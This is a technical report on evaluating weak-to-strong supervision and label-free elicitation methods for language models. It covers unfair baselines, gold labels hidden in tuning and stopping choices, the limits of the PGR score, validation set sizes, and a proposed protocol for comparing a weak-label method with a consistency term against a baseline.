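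Llama models usually process a space and the word after it as one token, so in their training text a separate space token rarely comes before a word and more often comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is", a model continues with "Paris", but when the prompt ended with a space, it continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly and raised accuracy with randomly labelled examples by more. ICM's published scores come from prompts with the trailing space, so they may also be too low, which makes direct comparisons with newer baselines uncertain.

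Similar problems affect reinforcement learning. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including three that reward a model's own confidence. Most reported a score for the untrained model that was well below official figures or those from standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when evaluated correctly. Chandak and colleagues note that better answer formats, answer parsing and sampling temperatures, along with a few examples in the prompt, could achieve the same elicitation without training.

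An underestimated score for the untrained model matters less when comparing two trained methods, since both have had a chance to learn the answer format. For example, the gain from TraPO's unlabelled problems doesn't depend on whether the untrained model's score is accurate.

### Examples with random labels

Randomly labelled examples in the prompt are another simple baseline, since they show the model the task and the answer format. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. If a combined method gains 10 points over a prompt without examples, its labels may therefore have contributed nothing.

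They used this baseline to find out why ICM works. They split the method into five parts:

1. starting with a few randomly labelled examples;
2. bootstrapping, in which the model's answers in one round become the examples for the next;
3. bootstrapping with only the most confident answers;
4. enforcing logical consistency between answers;
5. searching for labels that predict one another.

They then built methods that needed less compute from the first four parts, leaving out the search for mutually predictable labels, which is ICM's central idea. For each method, they measured what share of the gap it closed between the untrained model with no examples and the same model with gold labels. In the prompting tests, the gold labels were examples in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they had the method label 512 training examples, trained the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next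 batch.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels therefore closed more than half of the gap, and bootstrapping with a logical rule closed nearly all of it. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping bases each new label on earlier ones and so may produce labels that predict each other, even though it doesn't optimize for this.

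The parts that mattered differed from dataset to dataset.

| Dataset | Effect of random labels in the prompt | What was enough to come close to gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | About as good as gold labels | Random labels for prompting; consistent zero-shot answers for fine-tuning |
| GSM8K | Four examples added about 10 points, but gold labels did better | Consistent zero-shot answers for fine-tuning; prompting needed at least two rounds of bootstrapping for much improvement |
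| TruthfulQA | Four examples added about 13 points | Repeated bootstrapping helped; consistent zero-shot answers weren't enough |
| Author's gender | Accuracy was clearly worse than with no examples | One round of bootstrapping |

"Consistent zero-shot answers" are the untrained model's own answers after a simple repair to make them consistent. For example, on GSM8K the repair marks the model's highest-rated solution as true, along with any others that reach the same number, and marks the rest as false. If the model rates none of the solutions as likely to be true, the repair marks them all as false. Selecting the highest-confidence answers helped on TruthfulQA after one round of bootstrapping, but made little difference after more rounds.

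Shrivastava and colleagues applied the logical rule only to training data. At test time, the rule would need several candidate answers to each question, and a real user may have only one. Applying it at test time would give an especially large advantage on GSM8K, because every test question comes with exactly one right and one wrong solution.

TruthfulQA is a poor choice for comparing methods that use logical rules, because its rule relies on the gold labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and four of the answers offered are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule requires them to have the same label. Because the answers contradict each other, labelling them all true is implausible, and ICM's score favours labelling them all false. The search can therefore label all four correctly without any information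 about which city is correct.

### Cost, repeatability and larger training sets

The simpler methods matter more because Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results, even though they used the official code and checked with its developers that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires gold labels. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

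ICM also takes a lot of compute. It predicts every label already in the set to decide on each new one, so the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of examples. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four H200 GPUs. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples per prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Anyone who adds gold or weak labels to ICM should therefore check whether bootstrapping with the same labels and logical rule does as well. The first round of bootstrapping prompts could use those labels instead of the model's zero-shot answers.

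These simple methods did well with training sets of about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples of GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around 10 more percentage points. The label-free methods gained less (in most cases nothing) or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, avoided the collapse, but the methods that used random labels or bootstrapping still did no better than with the small training set. They didn't test ICM at this size.

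Gold labels are a much stronger baseline when there are many of them. Their advantage is also probably bigger on harder data than on Alpaca and GSM8K, which are balanced and have no obvious rival concept. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on these datasets isn't a demanding standard. In the discussion under their post, they describe a better standard, which is to solve 90% of the problem on stress tests that resemble the real situation, including new tests that other people build.

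### Training on the gold labels directly

Researchers in weak supervision had found the problem of hidden gold labels before most of the methods in this report existed. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined five methods for training on weak labels, which usually came from simple rules such as "label a review positive if it contains certain words". The methods used gold validation labels to choose settings or stopping points, and in two cases to reweight or correct the training labels, even though they appeared to need only weak labels for training. The standard validation sets were large, with 2,500 gold labels for film reviews and 12,000 for news topics.

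Zhu and colleagues trained a model directly on the gold validation labels. Across eight datasets, this beat the weak-label methods in almost every case. Without those labels, none of the weak-label methods did noticeably better than the weak labels themselves.

They then reduced the number of gold labels. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, did better than training on the gold labels alone. With ten per class, training on the gold labels alone usually did as well as COSINE or better on the text classification tasks. Finding the names of people and places in text required more gold labels to match COSINE, with 50 labelled sentences needed on one dataset and 400 on the other. Even 400 was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE trained on.

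The fairest simple baseline fine-tunes on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. In these tests, it matched or beat the more sophisticated methods, even when those methods were also followed by training on gold labels. With 50 gold labels per class, though, adding weak labels improved results by less than 1 percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

The choice of gold labels for the second stage also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues varied how often the gold labels agreed with the weak ones, accuracy was best at around 50% agreement and dropped substantially above 70%. Gold labels that match the weak ones don't correct anything and may reinforce the weak labels' biases. If the weak labels are 80% accurate, a random sample of gold labels will agree with them about 80% of the time, which is above the range that worked well. A combined method might instead collect gold labels where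 the strong model disagrees with the weak label. Its baseline should then be weak-then-gold training on the same gold labels, because the selection alone may explain the gain.

These experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards. Models of the same family with less pretraining fitted the errors in the weak labels more quickly, so pretraining gave some protection against those errors. Larger models may therefore get more from weak labels than these results suggest, but they may also need fewer gold labels.

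### A later test on harder tasks

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and looked for the crossover point, the number of gold labels at which training on them alone catches up with the best use of weak labels. The weak-label methods included training on weak labels and then on gold ones, which is harder to match than using gold labels only for validation. On four of six older datasets, the crossover came at fewer than 200 gold labels, which supports the 2023 result.

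The new tasks were harder, and weak labels were more useful on them. For sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, the crossover came after more than 1,000 gold labels. For detecting unfair terms in online contracts, 200 gold labels weren't enough to reach it. Better rules also helped. On ChemProt, which concerns relations between chemicals and proteins, rewriting them raised the crossover from about 800 gold labels to about 1,600, at least by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

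The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels for 77 types of bank question is only about 13 per type, close to the ten per class that often sufficed in 2023. In the contracts, over 90% of sentences belong to one class, so 200 labels contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. ChemProt has only ten classes, so this explanation doesn't fit it, but a crossover point can also make a small advantage look important. With the new rules, weak labels added 4.2 points of accuracy on ChemProt with 401 gold labels but only half a point with 803.

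The study's comparison also depends on how gold labels are counted. For several of these tasks, the people who wrote the rules first looked at about 250 gold-labelled examples, and the gold-only baseline doesn't get those labels. On MASSIVE18, which involves classifying requests to a voice assistant, weak-then-gold training with 127 gold labels reached 81.1%, compared with 75.3% for the 127 gold labels alone. Counting the examples behind the rules brings the weak-label method's total to about 377 gold labels, while training on 254 gold labels alone gave 82.0%. The weak-label method might regain its lead if it also trained on the extra 250, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

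### Dividing a budget between weak and gold labels

Mallen and Belrose accounted for label costs explicitly in 2024, pricing weak labels at a tenth of gold ones and including validation labels in the budget. They also explain why the best purchase shifts from weak labels to a mixture, and then to gold labels, as the budget grows. At first, even noisy labels improve the model. Once there are enough weak labels, spending more on them improves it little, and gold labels become the better purchase.

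The best mix at $257 was nine weak labels to one gold label, or roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones, so more than half of the money went on gold labels even though they were only a tenth of the total. When the weak labels were more accurate, using them alone worked better, so the range of budgets where a mixture was best became less pronounced.

They also tested several cheap additions to weak-then-gold training with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows the highest average accuracy across three tasks at each budget.

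| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then gold | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| The same, with two weakly labelled examples in each prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| The same, with a confidence loss in the weak stage | 59% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| The same, with gold labels bought where the model is least sure | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
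| Examples in the prompt, without training | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

With a $65 budget, including the two examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 5 points and cost almost nothing. Whether the examples had weak or gold labels made little difference, which fits the findings on random labels. A combined method that includes examples in its prompt should therefore be compared with a baseline that does too. With a $257 budget, buying gold labels where the model was least sure raised accuracy by 2 points, but this labelling can't start until the first stage of training finishes. Standard deviations across three runs were mostly 1 to 3 points, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

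The confidence loss never helped. At $257, two rows of the eight-cell table test this directly, comparing weak and gold labels with and without a confidence term. The loss might do better with a larger student, as it did in the original GPT-4 experiments. The batches here also contained only eight examples, which makes the loss's moving threshold noisy. Still, for a model of this size, adding two examples to the prompt worked better than adding the confidence loss.

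With larger models, gold labels become more worthwhile relative to weak ones. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on a yes-no version of MMLU with only ten gold labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, and it reached 92%. They found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying. GPT-4o-mini had already had training beyond pretraining, so the result isn't directly comparable with those for the Llama models. But when a combined method is tested on a current model with "a few" gold labels, those labels may be enough by themselves.

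### Choosing the ceiling

The share of the performance gap that a method closes depends on which gold-label score is the ceiling. Suppose an untrained model scores 60% and a combined method scores 77%. Fine-tuning scores 78% with 2,000 gold labels and 88% with 30,000. The combined method then closes 94% of the gap to the first ceiling but only 61% of the gap to the second. These numbers are invented, but Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar difference of about 10 points between ceilings.

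They argue that the larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. If so, the smaller run is the better ceiling for a study of elicitation. The larger one is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for labels, who wants the best model and doesn't care where its ability comes from. A study can serve both purposes by reporting both results and the number of gold labels used for each.

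The ceiling should also use the same kind of training as the method. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, a gold-trained probe scored 10 points lower than full fine-tuning, so a combined probe that nearly matched it would look almost perfect compared with the gold-trained probe but fairly weak compared with full fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues use gold examples as the ceiling for prompts and a gold-trained probe as the ceiling for probes. This shows how much each kind of method loses for lack of labels, but not whether fine-tuning would have been better than either.

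Even a well-chosen ceiling comes from one training recipe, and a better recipe can raise it. When Lang and colleagues used Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor on BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 33%. If more careful tuning had raised their ceiling from 89.9% to 92.9%, the same student would have had a PGR of 26%.

Changing the ceiling can change the order of two methods when PGR is averaged over several tasks, though it never changes their order on a single task. Suppose method X gains 2 points on a task where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 4 points, and 4 points on a task where the gap is 20. Its average PGR is 35%. Method Y gains 1 point on the first task and 8 on the second, for an average of 32.5%. If more gold labels raised the first task's ceiling and widened its gap to 8 points, X would fall to 22.5% and Y to 26.3%, so Y would rank higher even though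 neither method's accuracy had changed. Reporting the accuracies for each task alongside the average PGR lets readers check for this.

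## Tuning, stopping and scoring without hidden labels

Researchers who compare these methods have to decide when to stop training, how heavily to weight a consistency term and how to word the prompt. The easiest way to choose is to try several options and keep the one that scores best against gold labels. Someone who has only weak labels can't do this, so they may not be able to match the published score.

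Each of these choices has an alternative that needs no gold labels for the target task.

| Choice | How gold labels get in | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | Keeping the checkpoint with the best gold accuracy | Stop on held-out weak labels, or after a length fixed in advance |
| Weight of the consistency term | Keeping the best of several values | Fix it on other tasks and count the gold labels used there |
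| Prompt | Rewording it until accuracy rises | Write several in advance and average the predictions |
| Probe layer | Reporting the best layer | Use a middle layer, or the one with the lowest label-free loss |
| Probe sign | Reporting the better of the two | Use the sign that agrees with most weak labels |
| Random seed | Reporting the best run | Average all the runs |

The alternatives usually cost some accuracy. They can also change which method comes out ahead, because some methods lose more than others.

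### Choosing when to stop

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they also selected the checkpoint with the best gold accuracy, which they call cheating. Across all supervisor-student pairs, the gold-selected checkpoint had a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than the final checkpoint and 10 points higher than the one selected with weak labels.

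When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping on gold labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points with naive training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues note that the best accuracies may be slightly too high, because each is the highest of many noisy measurements and so partly reflects luck.

Using weak labels to decide when to stop training can give a poor stopping point, because the student scores higher when it copies the labels' errors. Suppose the weak labels on a yes-no task are 70% accurate, and the student changes as follows.

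| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Student correct where the weak label is right | 85% | 95% |
| Student correct where the weak label is wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| Agreement with weak labels | 71.5% | 87.5% |

Stopping on weak labels selects the late checkpoint by a wide margin, although the early one is more accurate.

Stopping on gold labels instead of weak ones can reverse a ranking. For example, naive training might have a PGR of 50% and the confidence loss 57% when both stop on weak labels. Adding the gains that Burns and colleagues measured from stopping on gold labels, 15 and 5 points, puts naive training ahead by 65% to 62%. The same gains would erase any lead of less than 10 points for the confidence loss. If only the naive run stopped on gold labels, even a 14-point lead would disappear.

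The comparison with weak-label stopping is the relevant one for someone without gold labels. The confidence loss helps partly by making a badly chosen stopping point less harmful, but this can't explain the largest gain in the original experiments, where the median PGR rose by about 55 points.

Using gold labels to decide when to stop training is reasonable if the user will have those labels too, but the comparison should then include a model trained on them, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

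### Probe layers, signs and loss weights

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on three datasets. For each, they reported the highest accuracy that CCS reached at any layer with either sign. Accuracy varied a lot between layers, so this choice mattered.

| Dataset | CCS, best layer and sign | Fine-tuning on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% |

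Here the hidden labels helped the baseline, CCS, so they can't explain ICM's lead, but they make CCS look better than it would be in use. Its score on Alpaca may come entirely from using those labels to select the sign and layer. With 933 test examples, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the probes at eight layers guessed independently, picking the better sign for each and then the best layer would give an accuracy of about 53%.

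A combined method reported in this way would get an unfair advantage. The CCS-based method in the automated-researcher project avoids the problem by taking the layer with the lowest CCS loss and the sign that agrees with most weak labels. This rule can pick a bad layer, because a low CCS loss doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth, but a user without hidden labels could follow it. EleutherAI trained probes on layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. They also tried earlier and later layers and other settings and found nothing obviously better, so in that case using a fixed middle layer did little harm.

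Canavan and colleagues chose the layer using labels on ordinary GSM8K problems, which amounts to tuning on another task when the test is their political statements. The advantage is more direct on their modified GSM8K tests, because the labels came from the same kind of problem as the test.

Loss weights are harder to choose without labels. In ICM, Wen and colleagues could use the speed of the search, instead of a validation set, to decide when to lower the weight α. But a fast search isn't necessarily accurate, and most consistency terms provide no such signal.

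Burns and colleagues instead tuned on smaller models and eight of their datasets. They scored their methods against gold labels many times during tuning, so the reliable results are those on GPT-4 and the datasets not used for tuning. This approach still needs gold labels for related tasks, and a paper that uses it should report how many.

### Prompts chosen with a few labels

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested how well a prompt can be chosen using only a handful of gold labels. Earlier papers had described methods as "few-shot" because they learned from a few examples, but had used large validation sets to choose prompts and settings. Perez and colleagues allowed only the few examples, which they called true few-shot learning.

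They used nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and 41 types of factual question, such as where someone was born. Each question type had up to 16 prompts and five labelled examples. They chose between prompts in two ways:

- Cross-validation hides each example in turn and measures how well the model predicts its answer from the other four.
- Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each answer from the examples before it, much like the code length used to separate elicitation from teaching.

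Both methods closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, leaving the chosen prompts 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and there was roughly a 27% chance that it would lower accuracy by around 13%. Neither using up to 40 examples nor spending more compute on the choice consistently improved the results.

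Perez and colleagues found the same problem with training settings. They tested 16 combinations of stopping point and one other setting for ADAPET, a leading few-shot method at the time. Each training set had 32 examples.

| How the settings were chosen | Average score on eight language tasks |
|---|---|
| Best on validation labels | 77.2% |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 73.9% |
| Minimum description length | 73.4% |
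| Cross-validation | 73.0% |
| Worst on validation labels | 69.4% |

ADAPET's published score of 77.3% was higher than those of two earlier methods, iPET (76.8%) and PET (74.1%). With average settings, it scores lower than both. The corrected ranking is also uncertain, because Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone could have designed the earlier methods without looking at validation scores.

A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples. The models are old, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, anyone with 30 gold labels is probably better off training on them, or putting them in the prompt, and choosing the settings some other way.

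Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt or loss. A method that trains on 16 gold labels but needs 500 more for tuning has used 516. If it borrows settings that other researchers tuned on the same benchmark, their labels count too, because they still shaped the result.

### What a small validation set can decide

If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n random gold labels has a standard error of

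√(a(1 − a) / n)

If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error with 100 labels is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so the measured accuracy will fall between about 72% and 88% in 95% of samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

Comparing two settings on the same examples is more precise, because examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose one setting is 2 percentage points more accurate than another, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. The last column gives the approximate chance of picking the better setting, with ties broken at random.

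| Gold labels | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Chance of choosing the better setting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 62% |
| 100 | 4 points | 74% |
| 400 | 2 points | 90% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 99% |

With 100 labels, then, the choice is wrong about a quarter of the time. Trying more settings also inflates the validation score of the chosen one. If 16 settings are equally good and each pair differs on 10% of examples, as above, the setting that scores best on 100 labels will appear about 4 points better than it is. Its validation score therefore can't replace a score on fresh test data.

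Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) raised this problem for image classifiers in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, often with a consistency or confidence term. A standard test on photographs of house numbers used 1,000 labels for training but about 7,000 for validation, though in practice anyone with that many labels would train on them.

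Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring accuracy to within 1 point with 95% confidence could take nearly 20,000 labels. Their formula holds for any accuracy, which makes it cautious. At 80% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,100, still far more than a few-label method has. They also scored several trained models on validation sets of different sizes. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 labels but not with 100, even when comparing them on the same examples.

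Weak labels are more plentiful, and they would work for validation if their errors were random. With 30% random errors, a model that is 80% accurate agrees with 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels. Each extra point of accuracy raises agreement by 0.4 points, so the more accurate model still tends to score higher. Estimating accuracy equally precisely takes about nine times as many weak labels as gold labels. If the errors are systematic, no number of weak labels is enough, because the model that copies the errors best has the highest agreement.

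### Equal tuning effort

A method can also outperform a baseline because its inventors spent more time tuning it. To prevent this, Oliver and colleagues ran 1,000 tuning trials for each semi-supervised method and another 1,000 for a model that used only the labelled images.

One of the methods, the Π-model, penalises a network for giving different predictions when it processes the same image twice with random changes. With 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it lowered the error rate from 20.3% to 16.4%, a drop of 3.9 points. An earlier paper had reported a drop of 22.5 points, from 34.9% to 12.4%. The drop was smaller this time partly because the baseline was much better. The networks differed, so tuning doesn't explain the whole change. But another earlier paper, supposedly using the same network as the first earlier paper, had already reported a baseline error of 20.7%.

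The unlabelled images still helped after equal tuning, and the best method reached 13.1% error. But a network trained first on ImageNet, a different labelled dataset, and then on the 4,000 labels reached 12.1% without any unlabelled images, although Oliver and colleagues hadn't tuned it for this purpose. It reached 12.9% when they removed the ImageNet classes similar to those in the target dataset. They also found that adding unlabelled images from classes outside the labelled set could make a method perform worse than using no unlabelled images, although they didn't retune for that test.

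Unequal tuning can also hurt a combined method. Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase its inputs and added a loss that rewarded it for making the same prediction on both versions. The loss did not improve results on the language tasks they tried, but they had not fully tuned it and say that their unsuccessful methods might work with more effort, so the result is weak evidence against this kind of consistency loss.

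### Problems with PGR as a score

A 1-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and by 0.25 if the gap is 4 points.

The other two scores contain errors as well. If all three have independent standard errors of σ, and the gap is G, the standard error of PGR is approximately

(σ / G) × √(1 + (1 − PGR)² + PGR²)

With σ = 1 point and a PGR of 0.5, the standard error of the PGR is 0.06 for a 20-point gap and 0.31 for a 4-point gap. Testing all three models on the same examples reduces this error, because some of the errors in their scores cancel out.

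If the ceiling falls below the supervisor, PGR is no longer meaningful. With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling at 79% and a student at 82%, PGR is −2, even though the student beat both. EleutherAI avoided the worst cases by dropping four datasets on which every model had an AUC above 0.999. Even so, some of its probe results had PGRs too low to fit on its graph.

Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across their language tasks, which keeps a few extreme values from dominating. But a median can hide serious failures, as in these invented results.

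| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Combined method | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The combined method has the higher median, although it improves results on only one of the five tasks and makes them much worse on two. The median of the five differences is zero. Reporting the difference on each task would show these losses, as would counting the tasks on which the student scores below its supervisor.

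Another option is to add the students' gains over all tasks and divide by the sum of the gaps. This stops tasks with tiny gaps from having a large influence. Suppose one task has a 20-point gap and another has a 4-point gap, and the students' scores have independent standard errors of 1 point. The pooled ratio then has a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the average of the two PGRs.

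If a change to training would also help a model trained on gold labels, keeping the old ceiling overstates PGR. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chat replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. Because this also improved training on gold labels, they gave the ceiling model the same extra step. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points. For example, suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the student improves from 70% to 72% and the ceiling improves from 80% to 83%. PGR rises from 0.33 to 0.39 with the new ceiling, but would appear to rise to 0.47 with the old one.

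PGR also doesn't account for how well the strong model could do before fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A student can therefore have a positive PGR because it beats its supervisor, even though training on weak labels made it worse. To notice this, readers need the raw scores of the supervisor, the student, the ceiling and the strong model before fine-tuning.

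### A protocol for one comparison

Suppose someone has 10,000 weak labels and 100 gold ones for each task and wants to know whether a consistency term is worth adding. The baseline trains on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. The combined method does the same but adds the consistency term to the first stage. Other rows of the eight-cell design can follow the same steps.

1. **Split each dataset into five parts.** The first has gold labels for training the supervisor. The second and third have weak labels, for training the student and for deciding when to stop. The fourth holds the 100 gold labels, and the fifth is a gold-labelled test set. EleutherAI used four of these parts, all except the small gold set. Keep examples that share a question in the same part, as Burns and colleagues did, so that the student doesn't meet test questions during training.

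2. **Count the labels.** Either method may use the 100 gold labels for training or tuning, but no others from that task. Report the gold labels from development tasks separately, because a user would need similar tasks to repeat the tuning.

3. **Tune both methods equally.** Choose a few development tasks and give each method the same number of trials, such as 40. The combined method has more settings to explore with those trials, which is a real cost of using it. Then fix the settings, prompts, probe layers and stopping rule.

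4. **Test on untouched tasks.** Nobody should have used these tasks to develop or tune either method. Retuning the settings on a new task, as Wen and colleagues did for maths and code, leaves it only partly untouched. Score each method's final predictions once and report the number of test evaluations, unlike in the automated-researcher project, where agents could query the test score without limit. Leave tests with parts removed until afterwards.

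5. **Repeat with several seeds.** Run both methods with the same five seeds, and draw a new set of 100 gold labels each time, since a lucky set could favour either method. Report the average and the spread. If one method averages the predictions of several models, the other should do so too.

6. **Add a salient false cue.** Make copies of some untouched tasks and insert a remark endorsing a random answer, as in the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues. In another set of copies, state the weak supervisor's answer, as Burns and colleagues did. The first kind tests whether a method follows an irrelevant feature, and the second whether it copies the supervisor when that is easy. Don't retune for either.

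7. **Compare the methods task by task.** Subtract the baseline's accuracy from the combined method's on each task, using the same test examples and averaging over seeds. Then analyse these differences.

The number of tasks matters more than the size of each test set when the benefit varies a lot from task to task. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 4 points across 16 tasks, its average has a standard error of 1 point. The 95% interval then extends about 2.1 points either side of the average, so an average gain of 3 points would be convincing but a gain of 1 point wouldn't. Larger test sets would hardly narrow this interval if most of the variation comes from real differences between tasks rather than sampling noise.

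Closely related datasets shouldn't count as separate evidence. The collection that Burns and colleagues used has four datasets from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, and EleutherAI included SciQ both with and without supporting passages. Averaging within each family of datasets before the analysis prevents one family from determining the result.

It is best to write down the criteria for success before scoring the test set. Zhang and colleagues count weak labels as useful only if a model trained with them does significantly better than one trained on the validation labels alone. A similar rule for this comparison might require an average gain of at least 2 points, a 95% interval that excludes zero, and a drop in accuracy under the false cues that is no larger than the baseline's.
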